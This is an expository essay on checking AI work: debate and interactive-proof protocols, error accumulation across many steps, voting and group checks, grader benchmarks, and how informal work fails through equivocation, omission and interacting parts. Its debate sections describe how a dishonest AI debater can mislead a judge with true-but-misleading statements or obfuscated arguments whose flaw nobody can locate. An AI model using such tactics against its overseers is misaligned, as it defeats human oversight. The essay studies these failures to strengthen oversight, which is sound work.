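The parts of a computation clearly imply the claim because the two halves meet at the same midpoint, but this is less certain for an argument in prose. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates they ran in 2020 with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters made statements that were each true but misleading together, which left the opponent with no false statement to challenge. The remedy was to let the opponent dispute whether the statements supported the answer. Other debaters used a vague term early and chose its meaning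 later, once they knew which meaning they needed. To counter this with AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano suggest saving a copy of the system when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to the later debate.

A judge can settle the last step of a dispute without knowing the field. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof of thousands of pages in a field the judge has never studied. Both sides agree that free functors are the left adjoints of forgetful functors, and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that its uniqueness follows from the points both sides accept. Not every dispute will end in a step like this, and judges also make mistakes.

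The third premise matters most, because the whole gain over a spot check comes from the critic knowing which half contains the bad step. A critic who chose a half at random in every round would reach a single bad step with probability 1/1,024, which is no better than picking one step at random.

The 2018 paper includes one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start. The players couldn't misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested how well they selected evidence, not whether they could find a flaw in an argument.

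### A flaw that neither side can find

In their debates about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that was wrong somewhere, without either side knowing where. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, which are far harder to find. In a slightly tidied version, the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. These two statements together imply the claim, since any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root. The honest critic knows that at least one of the statements is false, but not which. A critic who could always tell which one to dispute could find a factor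 by repeatedly halving the range.

If a critic says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge learns little, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. Suppose an argument has 50 steps and the critic gives each a 98% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all right is only 36%, so the critic can reject the argument without seriously disputing any one step. The judge can examine a few steps, but will probably find nothing wrong whether or not the argument is correct.

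The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the sub-claim the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has been allowed to assume enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

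One objection is that the judge could learn to recognise such tricks. Barnes and Christiano accept this for RSA-2048, where a judge might be persuaded that factoring is the harder task. They found no such giveaway in their physics arguments, where honest arguments were also long and one wrong step could ruin them too. These are a few worked examples, so they don't show how often AI systems would argue this way. Still, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reach the right answer.

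### Writing the whole argument out

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the prover must write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge. For the 1,024-step computation, the prover would have to supply every intermediate state at the start. The critic can then recheck each step and point to a wrong one, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater with limited computing power can always win because it never has to search for a flaw hidden inside a larger claim.

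The method assumes that the whole argument is short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a human could judge is too long to produce. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a prover defending a change to a large program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The human still has to judge only one step, but the halving no longer saves the debaters any work.

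### Putting odds on the parts

In *prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025), the prover still splits its claim into parts, but the critic, now called an *estimator*, gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a part and argue that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

The prover now loses when nobody can find the flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give both statements middling probabilities. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction, which requires knowing roughly where the factor is. If it doesn't know, the estimator's doubts about the whole claim stand.

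Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness and completeness guarantees. For soundness, an estimator with not much more computing power than a dishonest prover can beat that prover on average over the questions asked. The proof constructs this estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself. For completeness, an honest prover always wins if it can answer each part correctly and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the claim.

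The stability requirement rules out many correct arguments. The 50-step argument is unstable, since lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 98% lowers that of the whole from 100% to 36%. The method would reject such an argument even if every step were right, because it can't distinguish the argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable where the steps rest on imprecise human judgement. A programmer can often meet the requirement by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single test.

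The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each part given the others instead of the probability of each part on its own. Three of the current version's authors found and corrected the error.

### How many parts must be wrong?

If a false conclusion requires many false parts, the critic doesn't need to know which parts are false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a simpler method on this observation.

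Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. The prover says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so the prover has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks a paper at random from the prover's two-thirds therefore has at least a one-in-four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of picking a misdescribed one. If the prover instead claims 50 papers out of 99, a single misdescribed paper could change the result, and the critic might have to check all 50.

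Li and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds claim and 50 for the narrow majority. The critic can calculate it from the prover's answers and the rule for combining them. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that part. If the current claim is false, the move lands on another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. After *d* levels a human judges the remaining part, so if the original claim is false, the prover loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

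Splitting each part into 99 at each of five levels gives about 9.5 billion parts at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, one run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs expose it with 99% probability. Those runs require many human judgements, but far fewer than checking all 9.5 billion parts would. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

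The method gains nothing for the 1,024-step computation. When a claim needs both of its halves to be true, ρ is 2, so ten levels give 1/2¹⁰, again 1 in 1,024. A strict chain of reasoning is the worst case because a single wrong step invalidates it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method that only asks for human judgements can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a judge and an honest critic together need on the order of ρᵈ judgements, unless the critic already knows where the flaw is. Interactive proofs avoid this limit because the verifier can use the exact rule behind the answers, as sum-check uses the polynomial. For human judgement, that would mean reading the code of the judge's mind, which Li and colleagues think implausible. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives a method that needs only one prover for some computations that consult human judgement. According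 to Li and colleagues, however, either the result must hold even if a small share of the judgements are wrong, or the judgements must have an algebraic structure.

### Can AI systems act as provers?

Even when an interactive proof is complete, a particular AI system may fail to carry out the prover's part. Shu and colleagues tested this with 100 tasks. In 40, the AI agent had to pass several rounds with a verifier program, using protocols that included sum-check and Shamir's. In the other 60, it submitted a certificate or a formal proof. The agents could write and run code and had ten minutes per task.

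GPT-5.6-Sol passed 62 of the 100 tasks, Claude 5 Opus 59 and Kimi K3 22. On the 40 tasks with several rounds, they passed 24, 18 and 3 respectively. Every claim was true. The designers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6-Sol could finish when given a reference solution and that at least one weaker model failed, so the scores depend partly on that selection. Newer models would probably do better.

Many failures had little to do with mathematics. GPT-5.6-Terra made procedural errors, such as sending a malformed message or losing track of the exchange, in 45% of its runs on these 40 tasks. General advice about procedure raised its passes from 9 to 14, and an explanation of how each problem had been built raised them to 22. An AI system can thus be right about a claim and still fail to prove it to a sound verifier. The verifier's soundness protects users from false claims, but its rejection of a claim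 is only weak evidence that the claim is false.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make a person the verifier. In their main example, an AI system claims that the conference schedule it drew up has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, picks one at random and asks for the records that show it is met. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check that Lee's sessions don't overlap will fail whatever the AI system says. Each passed check adds a calculated amount of evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the total reaches a threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, provided that somebody can justify the assumed chance that each check exposes an error.

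Their figures show how weak random checks can be. With 100 requirements, a 5% risk and an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass more than 300 random checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and would miss a given conflict 1% of the time if the organiser's slips were independent. Random checks work much better on a claimed product of two large tables of numbers. Multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so five checks cut the risk of missing the error to about 3%. The algebra spreads the error, as in a PCP, but a schedule has no algebra to do this.

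The experiments used one language model to question another, with no human participants. On 198 hard science questions, Haiku 4.5 questioned Sonnet 4.6. The answers Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet was instructed to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% to 9% of cases. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Although the exchange had the form of an interactive proof, the theorem didn't apply because Haiku wasn't running prescribed checks with a known chance of exposing an error.

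### Claims without exact definitions

Unlike sum-check, debate doesn't need a formal language, so it could in principle settle claims about engineering, research or policy. It works best when a dispute comes down to a fact the judge can look up. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a critic objects to one function in a large change to a program. The prover traces the function's behaviour to a library and cites its documentation, and the critic replies that the system in use runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up the version number, even though the program has no formal specification.

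The rule for combining the parts is harder to settle informally. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on it before the debate begins. The example with published papers used a majority vote, but a critic might reasonably object that the papers share a flawed dataset, or that one careful study should outweigh ten poor ones. The debate would then be about what counts as good evidence, and splitting that question further might never lead to a step that the judge can look up. Missing parts cause a similar problem. If the critic objects that a safety case never considers fire, the judge has to decide whether fire matters, which may be as hard as the original question.

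Zhang and colleagues' guarantees exclude claims without a definite truth value, including contested judgements and creative work. Debate may still help a judge notice things about such claims. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that models trained to debate used more evidence from the text under discussion as they improved. Models trained to argue a case without an opponent repeated themselves more and learned tricks that worked only on their particular judge. These results are a good reason to give an AI system an opponent, but they do not bound how often a false claim wins.

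If a critic wins an informal debate by exposing a false step, others can check that step and see that the argument fails as it stands. A win for the prover shows only that this critic found no flaw that this judge could recognise. To certify the claim, someone would also have to show that the critic would have found a flaw if there had been one. In the hardest of Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, neither side could show this.

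## What happens when each check can be mistaken

Debate needs a judge who can settle small points correctly, and a formal proof needs a kernel that almost never accepts a bad step. Human and AI reviewers make mistakes far more often than Lean's kernel does. An error rate that hardly matters when checking one step can make the verdict on a long work unreliable, because the conclusion usually needs every step to be right.

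Suppose an AI system gets one step in 100 wrong. A reviewer passes every correct step and catches nine out of ten wrong ones, so about one passed step in 1,000 is wrong. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the probability that 1,000 passed steps are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The work as a whole therefore probably contains a mistake, even though most people would rely on any one of its steps.

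The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 29,511 cards. For that many steps to all be right with probability 99%, each may be wrong with probability at most 1 − 0.99^(1/29,511), or about 3.4 in ten million. No human reviewer is likely to be that reliable. To be 95% confident that one was, testers would have to watch the reviewer judge nearly nine million steps without a mistake.

False alarms add up in the same way, so fallible checks reduce completeness as well as soundness. A reviewer who wrongly rejects one correct step in 1,000 will find fault with a flawless 1,000-step work 63% of the time.

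### A bound that needs no independence

Real errors often aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil fifty steps. This can change the 37% a great deal, even if each step is still right with probability 0.999. If errors always came together, so that one work in 1,000 was wrong at every step and the rest were flawless, the whole would be right 99.9% of the time. If every work had exactly one wrong step, in a random place, the whole would never be right.

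The chance that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of each step's chance of being wrong. This is the *union bound*, and it holds however the errors are related. Adding the chances counts every case with an error at least once, and cases with several errors more than once, so the sum can be too high but never too low. The philosophers Adams and Levine give a version for logic, in which the probability that a valid inference's conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false.

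For 1,000 steps at 0.1% each, the sum is 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee. For 29,511 steps, the sum is at most 1% if each step is wrong with probability at most 0.01/29,511, which is again about 3.4 in ten million. So when the total risk is small, the error rate allowed per step is almost the same with or without the assumption of independence.

### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) illustrates the gap between the parts and the whole with an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also has good reason to believe that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems sensible. The puzzle doesn't depend on probabilities, but they show how it can arise. If a book has 1,000 statements, each independently 99.9% likely to be true, the chance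 that all of them are true is about 37%, so the author should expect a mistake somewhere.

Makinson's own tentative answer is that a set of beliefs can be irrational even if each belief in it is rational. The example shows only that each belief is rational, and the paradox comes from inferring that the whole set is rational too. Makinson admits that this answer has a drawback, since an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change some of them.

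Henry Kyburg had already given a more radical answer for lotteries. If it is reasonable to believe anything that is at least 99% probable, then in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. It is also reasonable to believe that one will win. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains, Kyburg gave up the principle that someone who rationally believes two claims may rationally believe them jointly. One objection is that if people may knowingly hold beliefs that can't all be true, it is unclear why a paradox should ever change their minds. Kyburg might reply that an inconsistency is tolerable when spread over a thousand beliefs but not when confined to three or four.

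*Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), a dissertation, takes the opposite side. It argues that a person can rationally hold inconsistent beliefs unless they know the beliefs are inconsistent, as the author of the preface does.

Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, takes a middle way by partly restoring the joining of claims as a "lossy" rule. The union bound gives a measure of the loss. If two claims are each at most 1% likely to be false, the joint claim is at most 2% likely to be false, and this bound rises with each added claim until the joint claim is no longer worth much. This seems the most practical view for somebody using AI output, because it directs attention to how many claims a decision depends on. Someone who looks up one entry in an AI-written encyclopedia takes on only the risk that that entry is wrong, while relying on the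 last line of a 1,000-step derivation means taking on the risk of all 1,000 steps.

### Hume's long sum

David Hume argued from the whole back to the parts in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise*. He observed that merchants don't fully trust a long column of figures, however skilled the accountant, and get more security from the way the accounts are arranged. He then imagined shortening the column one number at a time until only two were left to add, and could find no point where probability turned into certainty. If every addition were certain, the total would be certain too, "unless the whole can be different from all its parts". He concluded that even the simplest addition is only probable.

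By the union bound, if the total of 1,000 additions has a 1% chance of being wrong, at least one addition must have at least a 0.001% chance of being wrong. That doubt is real, but too small to be a reason to distrust 2 + 2. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) calls this part of the text the Uncertainty Argument and notes that one can dispute whether the argument reduces all knowledge to probability.

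Hume then made the much stronger claim that repeated checking would eventually remove all confidence in a sum. He argued that the judgement that a sum is probably right is itself fallible, so it needs a check, which needs another check, and so on, with each new doubt taking away some confidence. He concluded that belief can't come from reason alone, not that people should believe nothing.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, find the mistake in this regress, or at least in the way many philosophers have read it. On that reading, one multiplies the probabilities, as with the 1,000 steps. But a sum can be right even when the judgement about it is unsound, and the calculation has to add the probability of that happening. Suppose the sum is right with probability 0.9 if the judgement about it is sound and 0.5 if it isn't, and the same figures apply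 at every higher level. Confidence in the sum starts at 0.9, falls to 0.86 with the next doubt and to 0.844 with the one after, and settles at 5/6 instead of approaching zero, because each further doubt lowers it by less than the last.

This is reassuring if the worry is who checks the AI system that checks another AI system, because doubts about reviewers matter less the higher they are in the stack. The same isn't true of a chain of steps, where a mistake in step 900 can ruin the conclusion as thoroughly as one in step 2.

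### Asking more than once

The obvious fix is to check each step several times and take the majority verdict. If three independent checks are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

| Checks per step | Majority wrong on one step | All right over 1,000 steps | All right over 29,511 steps |
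|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | 0.015% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 75% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | 99% |

Seven mediocre checks per step are thus enough for a work the size of the Fermat proof, and the number needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the work's length. Voting makes the verdict on each step more reliable, but no number of checks will catch a fault that none of them covers.

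In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models asked to write out a whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

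Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for every move. Each call received the winning strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the position after it. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival, the rival reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability 1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ). Ordinary answers were wrong about one time in 1,000. At that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would leave a 65% chance of at least one mistake in the million moves, while requiring three cuts it to about 0.1%. The run finished without an error.

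This was possible partly because the prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the model didn't have to find one. The steps were also tiny, and the current position contained all the information needed for the next call. If each call had covered more moves, two answers would have had to match on every one of them, and the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

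The errors were also nearly independent. In two separate runs over 10,000 random positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and badly formatted answers also tended to come from muddled reasoning, so the system discarded both kinds and asked again. This contributed to the independence by reducing the number of positions where the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

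Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a system built from unreliable answers could be reliable over a very long run, and found that it could. They didn't test tasks where somebody first has to work out what the steps are.

### When the votes agree on the wrong answer

The same kind of voting failed on a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of *n* coloured pieces on a row of squares must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) again put the strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini became unreliable with more than 11 pieces a side, although a game with 11 a side takes only 143 moves.

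The model was almost never wrong on most moves, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time. Voting over repeated attempts makes errors on those moves more likely. If each vote has a 60% chance of going to the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. The model's average error rate over the whole game could still be low, so it is a poor guide to whether voting will work.

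Mistakes that all checkers share do damage even when they are rare. Suppose each checker is wrong on 1% of steps, and half of those are steps that every checker gets wrong. The majority is then wrong on at least 0.5% of steps, however many checkers there are, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake is below 1%.

Pushkin and Abbé found a partial remedy. When the votes on a move disagree, their system has the model play out the next eight moves. A bad move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. Forecasts that start one move earlier also count as votes. With this method, o4-mini could solve games with 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves. But the system looks ahead only when votes disagree, so if the model gave the same wrong answer every time, the system would accept it immediately.

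Another remedy is to mix different models. The moves that were hard for one model were mostly not the ones that were hard for another, so each could make up for the other's errors. It is uncertain how far this applies to other work, because independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

### Checks on groups of steps

Repetition asks the same question again. A different question about the same step can add more, much as Hume's merchants relied on the arrangement of the accounts. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, analyse systems in which some agents check single steps and others check whether a group of steps fits together. Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers *n* and *m* is even:

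1. *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.
2. *m* = 2*j* for some whole number *j*.
3. So *n* + *m* = 2*k* + 2*j* = 2(*k* + *j* + 1).
4. This is twice a whole number, so *n* + *m* is even.

The conclusion is true, but step 3 contains a slip, because 2*k* + 2*j* is 2(*k* + *j*). Four agents check one step each, and three more check groups. Some of them run out of time or can't decide.

| Check | Steps covered | Verdict |
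|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | valid |
| Single | 2 | valid |
| Single | 3 | none |
| Single | 4 | none |
| Group A | 1, 2, 3 | fails |
| Group B | 2, 3, 4 | none |
| Group C | 1, 4 | passes |

Group C passes, which requires both its steps to be valid, so step 4 is valid. Group A fails, so at least one of steps 1, 2 and 3 is wrong. The single checks have cleared steps 1 and 2, so the error must be in step 3, although the agent assigned to that step reported nothing.

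A pass is therefore more informative than a failure, because it clears every step in the group, whereas a failure identifies the bad step only if all the others are already cleared. If the check on step 2 had also given no verdict, group A's failure could have come from step 2 or step 3, and exchanging more messages would not have settled which. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that adding group checks with suitable overlaps removes every deadlock of this kind up to a chosen size. Their methods come from the theory of error-correcting codes, which engineers use to fill in missing parts of a message.

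The analysis makes a big assumption, that a verdict may be missing but is never wrong. With three copies of a verdict, any two can go missing and the third still gives the answer, but if two are wrong, the majority is wrong. A wrong verdict on one step can also lead the system to blame another. Suppose the slip were in step 2 and the agent checking step 2 had passed it. Group A would still fail, steps 1 and 2 would still count as valid, and the system would blame step 3, which is correct. The assumption suits a proof kernel that sometimes runs out of time, but it suits a language model much less well, and language models check the single steps in the example.

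### How good are the graders?

Researchers first used step-by-step grading mainly to train models. In *process supervision*, a model gets feedback on each step of its reasoning, while *outcome supervision* rewards only the final answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recounts the early results. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions, and their process-supervised model solved 78% of a set of competition problems, well ahead of an outcome-supervised one. Both the models and the problems are now dated. The results left open whether a grader trained on mathematics would recognise errors in medicine or law, where the steps are less distinct.

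Recchia and colleagues also point out that most studies of AI oversight measured only whether a judge accepted or rejected a solution. A judge can reject a flawed solution because of a step that was perfectly correct. ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions written by language models, rules this out by asking for the first wrong step, which human annotators have marked. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, used it to compare two methods: giving the model the whole solution at once, and asking it about one paragraph at a time. These are the results on 1,000 solutions to Olympiad-level problems:

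| Model | First error found: whole solution | First error found: by paragraph | Correct solutions passed: whole solution | Correct solutions passed: by paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 88.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 30.9% | 57.0% | 90.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 47.3% | 57.6% | 71.1% | 67.2% |

Splitting the solution helped all three models find errors, but they also rejected more correct solutions, as expected when each paragraph is another chance for a false alarm. Llama rejected many more. Even the best of these graders missed or misplaced more than 40% of the first errors, so a reviewer who catches nine in ten was a generous assumption for 2025. Current models are much stronger but still raise false alarms. In the 2026 audit of Lean benchmarks, about three in four of GPT-5.2's alarms were false.

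The same graders did far better when the steps were exact. Fang and colleagues gave them triangles of sums, in which each row adds up neighbouring numbers in the row above. A triangle that starts with eight numbers contains 28 additions, each of which can be checked without looking at the rest of the triangle. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 out of 100 when it judged the whole triangle and 98.1 when it judged one addition at a time. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of errors located and the share of correct triangles passed.

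A paragraph of a written solution can rarely be checked on its own. Fang and colleagues' method therefore supplied every earlier paragraph along with the one under review. Another method, which tried to pick out only the earlier statements that each step relied on, mostly scored lower. Supplying all the earlier paragraphs is a sensible precaution, but it makes the check much less local. By the last paragraph the grader is reading the entire solution again, and the longer the work, the more it has to read.

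## Why informal work can be wrong when every part looks right

A report, design or program can be wrong as a whole even if every part passes review. This would be true even if each reviewer checked one small part and always judged it correctly, so that no small errors could add up over a thousand steps.

If every line of a formal proof is correct, the theorem is true, because fixed rules connect the lines to the theorem. Engineering, research and prose have no such rules, so the whole can fail in at least four ways even when every part has been judged correctly. A word can change its meaning between parts, something the work needs can be missing, parts that are fine on their own can interact badly, and true statements can leave the reader with a false belief.

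### A word that changes its meaning

*Equivocation* is the use of one word in two senses in an argument that needs it to have a single sense.

Suppose an AI system writes a report estimating a phone app's monthly income. One section puts the number of users at 2 million, and a reviewer confirms this in the company's list of registered accounts. Another section puts average spending at $3 per user per month, and a second reviewer confirms this in the payment data, which cover only people who opened the app that month. A third reviewer checks that 2 million times $3 is $6 million. All three reviewers are right, but only 400,000 people opened the app that month, so the real income is $1.2 million.

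None of the reviewers could have found the error without reading beyond their own section. "User" meant a registered account in one place and an active customer in another, and both are normal meanings of the word. The multiplication makes sense only if the two meanings match, and the reviewer who checked it couldn't see that they differed because the word was the same in both places.

In prose, the meaning of a word often depends on text some distance away, whereas each name that Lean's kernel processes stands for a single definition. The research organisation Ought (2020) found an example of this problem in prose when it asked people to judge claims about film reviews. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The evidence included accurate quotations in which the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature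 adults. Other remarks in the review made this clear, such as that one of them was a college graduate, but these remarks were too scattered to fit into a short quotation. A judge who saw only the quotations had no reason to doubt the usual meaning of "kids".

### Something missing

An *omission* is the absence of something that the global claim needs. Unlike equivocation, an omission can occur even when everything on the page is true and consistent. Local checks miss omissions because they examine only the parts that are present.

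Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer imports a file with an empty name field. An AI agent finds the function that reads the name and adds a line to handle the empty case. The crash goes away, and a reviewer correctly approves every line of the change. But a second function, which handles files that arrive by email, has the same fault, and reviewing the change doesn't reveal it because that function isn't part of the change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written code, tests whether an agent that fixes a bug in one path through a program also fixes it in a sibling path.

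An omission can also build up from a series of sensible decisions. The method used in an early OpenAI experiment is vulnerable to this. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3, an early language model, to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. The researchers wanted to find out how people could supervise work that takes too long to check directly, and graders could work quickly without having read the entire books. The summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of the books they were as good as summaries by human writers.

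A detective novel might mention in passing in chapter 2 that the gardener is left-handed, and a good summary of that chapter would leave this out. In chapter 30 the detail identifies the murderer, but the model that combines the summaries isn't given the text of chapter 2. Someone who compares each summary with the text it was based on will approve every one, and the final summary still won't explain how the detective solved the case. The 5% figure doesn't measure this loss, because GPT-3 was a weak model by today's standards and could fall short in other ways.

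Ought's trials give a better idea of how people cope with missing pieces. In each trial, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if they believed it was false, supporting it with sub-claims and each sub-claim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step. Some saw one sub-claim with its quotations. Others saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

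The analysis covers 49 arguments, 25 of them for false claims, and 2,722 judgements. When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favourable pass mark, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought picked this pass mark after seeing the results, and performance depended heavily on the choice. Under another pass mark, a step passed if about three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than not. The method then accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

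In eight of those nine false claims, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. According to the sub-claims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of them established what the reviewer was glad to see spread, which was actually the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and the review contained no sentence about what the argument lacked.

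Strictly speaking, these judges made a mistake, because the main claim didn't follow from the sub-claims and a perfect judge would have rejected that step. The trials suggest that judging informal steps perfectly is hard, especially when the right answer depends on noticing that something is missing. They don't show that step-by-step judging fails even with perfect judges.

Splitting the arguments also hid good evidence. For six of the 12 true claims that the method rejected, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. Ought's example is a paragraph from a film review that describes a decent woman's run of bad luck. She deals with an old racist at work, sits in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, but no single sentence in it gives much indication of whether the film is good.

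### Parts that don't fit together

An *interaction failure* occurs when components that each pass their own checks produce a bad result together, even if none of them is missing anything.

The best-known example is Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999. During the flight to Mars, the spacecraft often fired small thrusters to control its orientation, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. One program on the ground calculated the size of each push, and another used those figures to work out the spacecraft's path. The first program gave its results in pound-force seconds, but the second treated them as newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so when the first program correctly recorded a push as 10, the second treated it as 10 newton-seconds instead of 44.5.

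Each program did its arithmetic correctly. The pushes were tiny, but their effects built up over the months. The navigators intended the orbiter to pass about 226 kilometres above the surface, but later estimates put it at about 57 kilometres, where the atmosphere was too thick for it to survive.

NASA's investigation board reported that a written specification required the figures to be in newton-seconds, so the first program did break a rule, and comparing its output with the specification would have exposed the fault. The failure still shows how little a check on the numbers alone can achieve, since a 10 written without a unit could be in any unit.

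Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost ten weeks later, is a clearer case. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the ground. The most likely cause of the loss is a brief signal that these sensors normally gave when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software would have treated this signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, writes that no component failed, since the legs behaved as expected and the software met its requirements.

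Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a system, not of its components. An engineer can test whether a valve opens at the right pressure, but examining the valve can't show whether the plant around it is safe. Calling the valve itself safe makes no sense without knowing what it is connected to. More reliable parts wouldn't have saved the lander, because its parts already worked as their designers intended.

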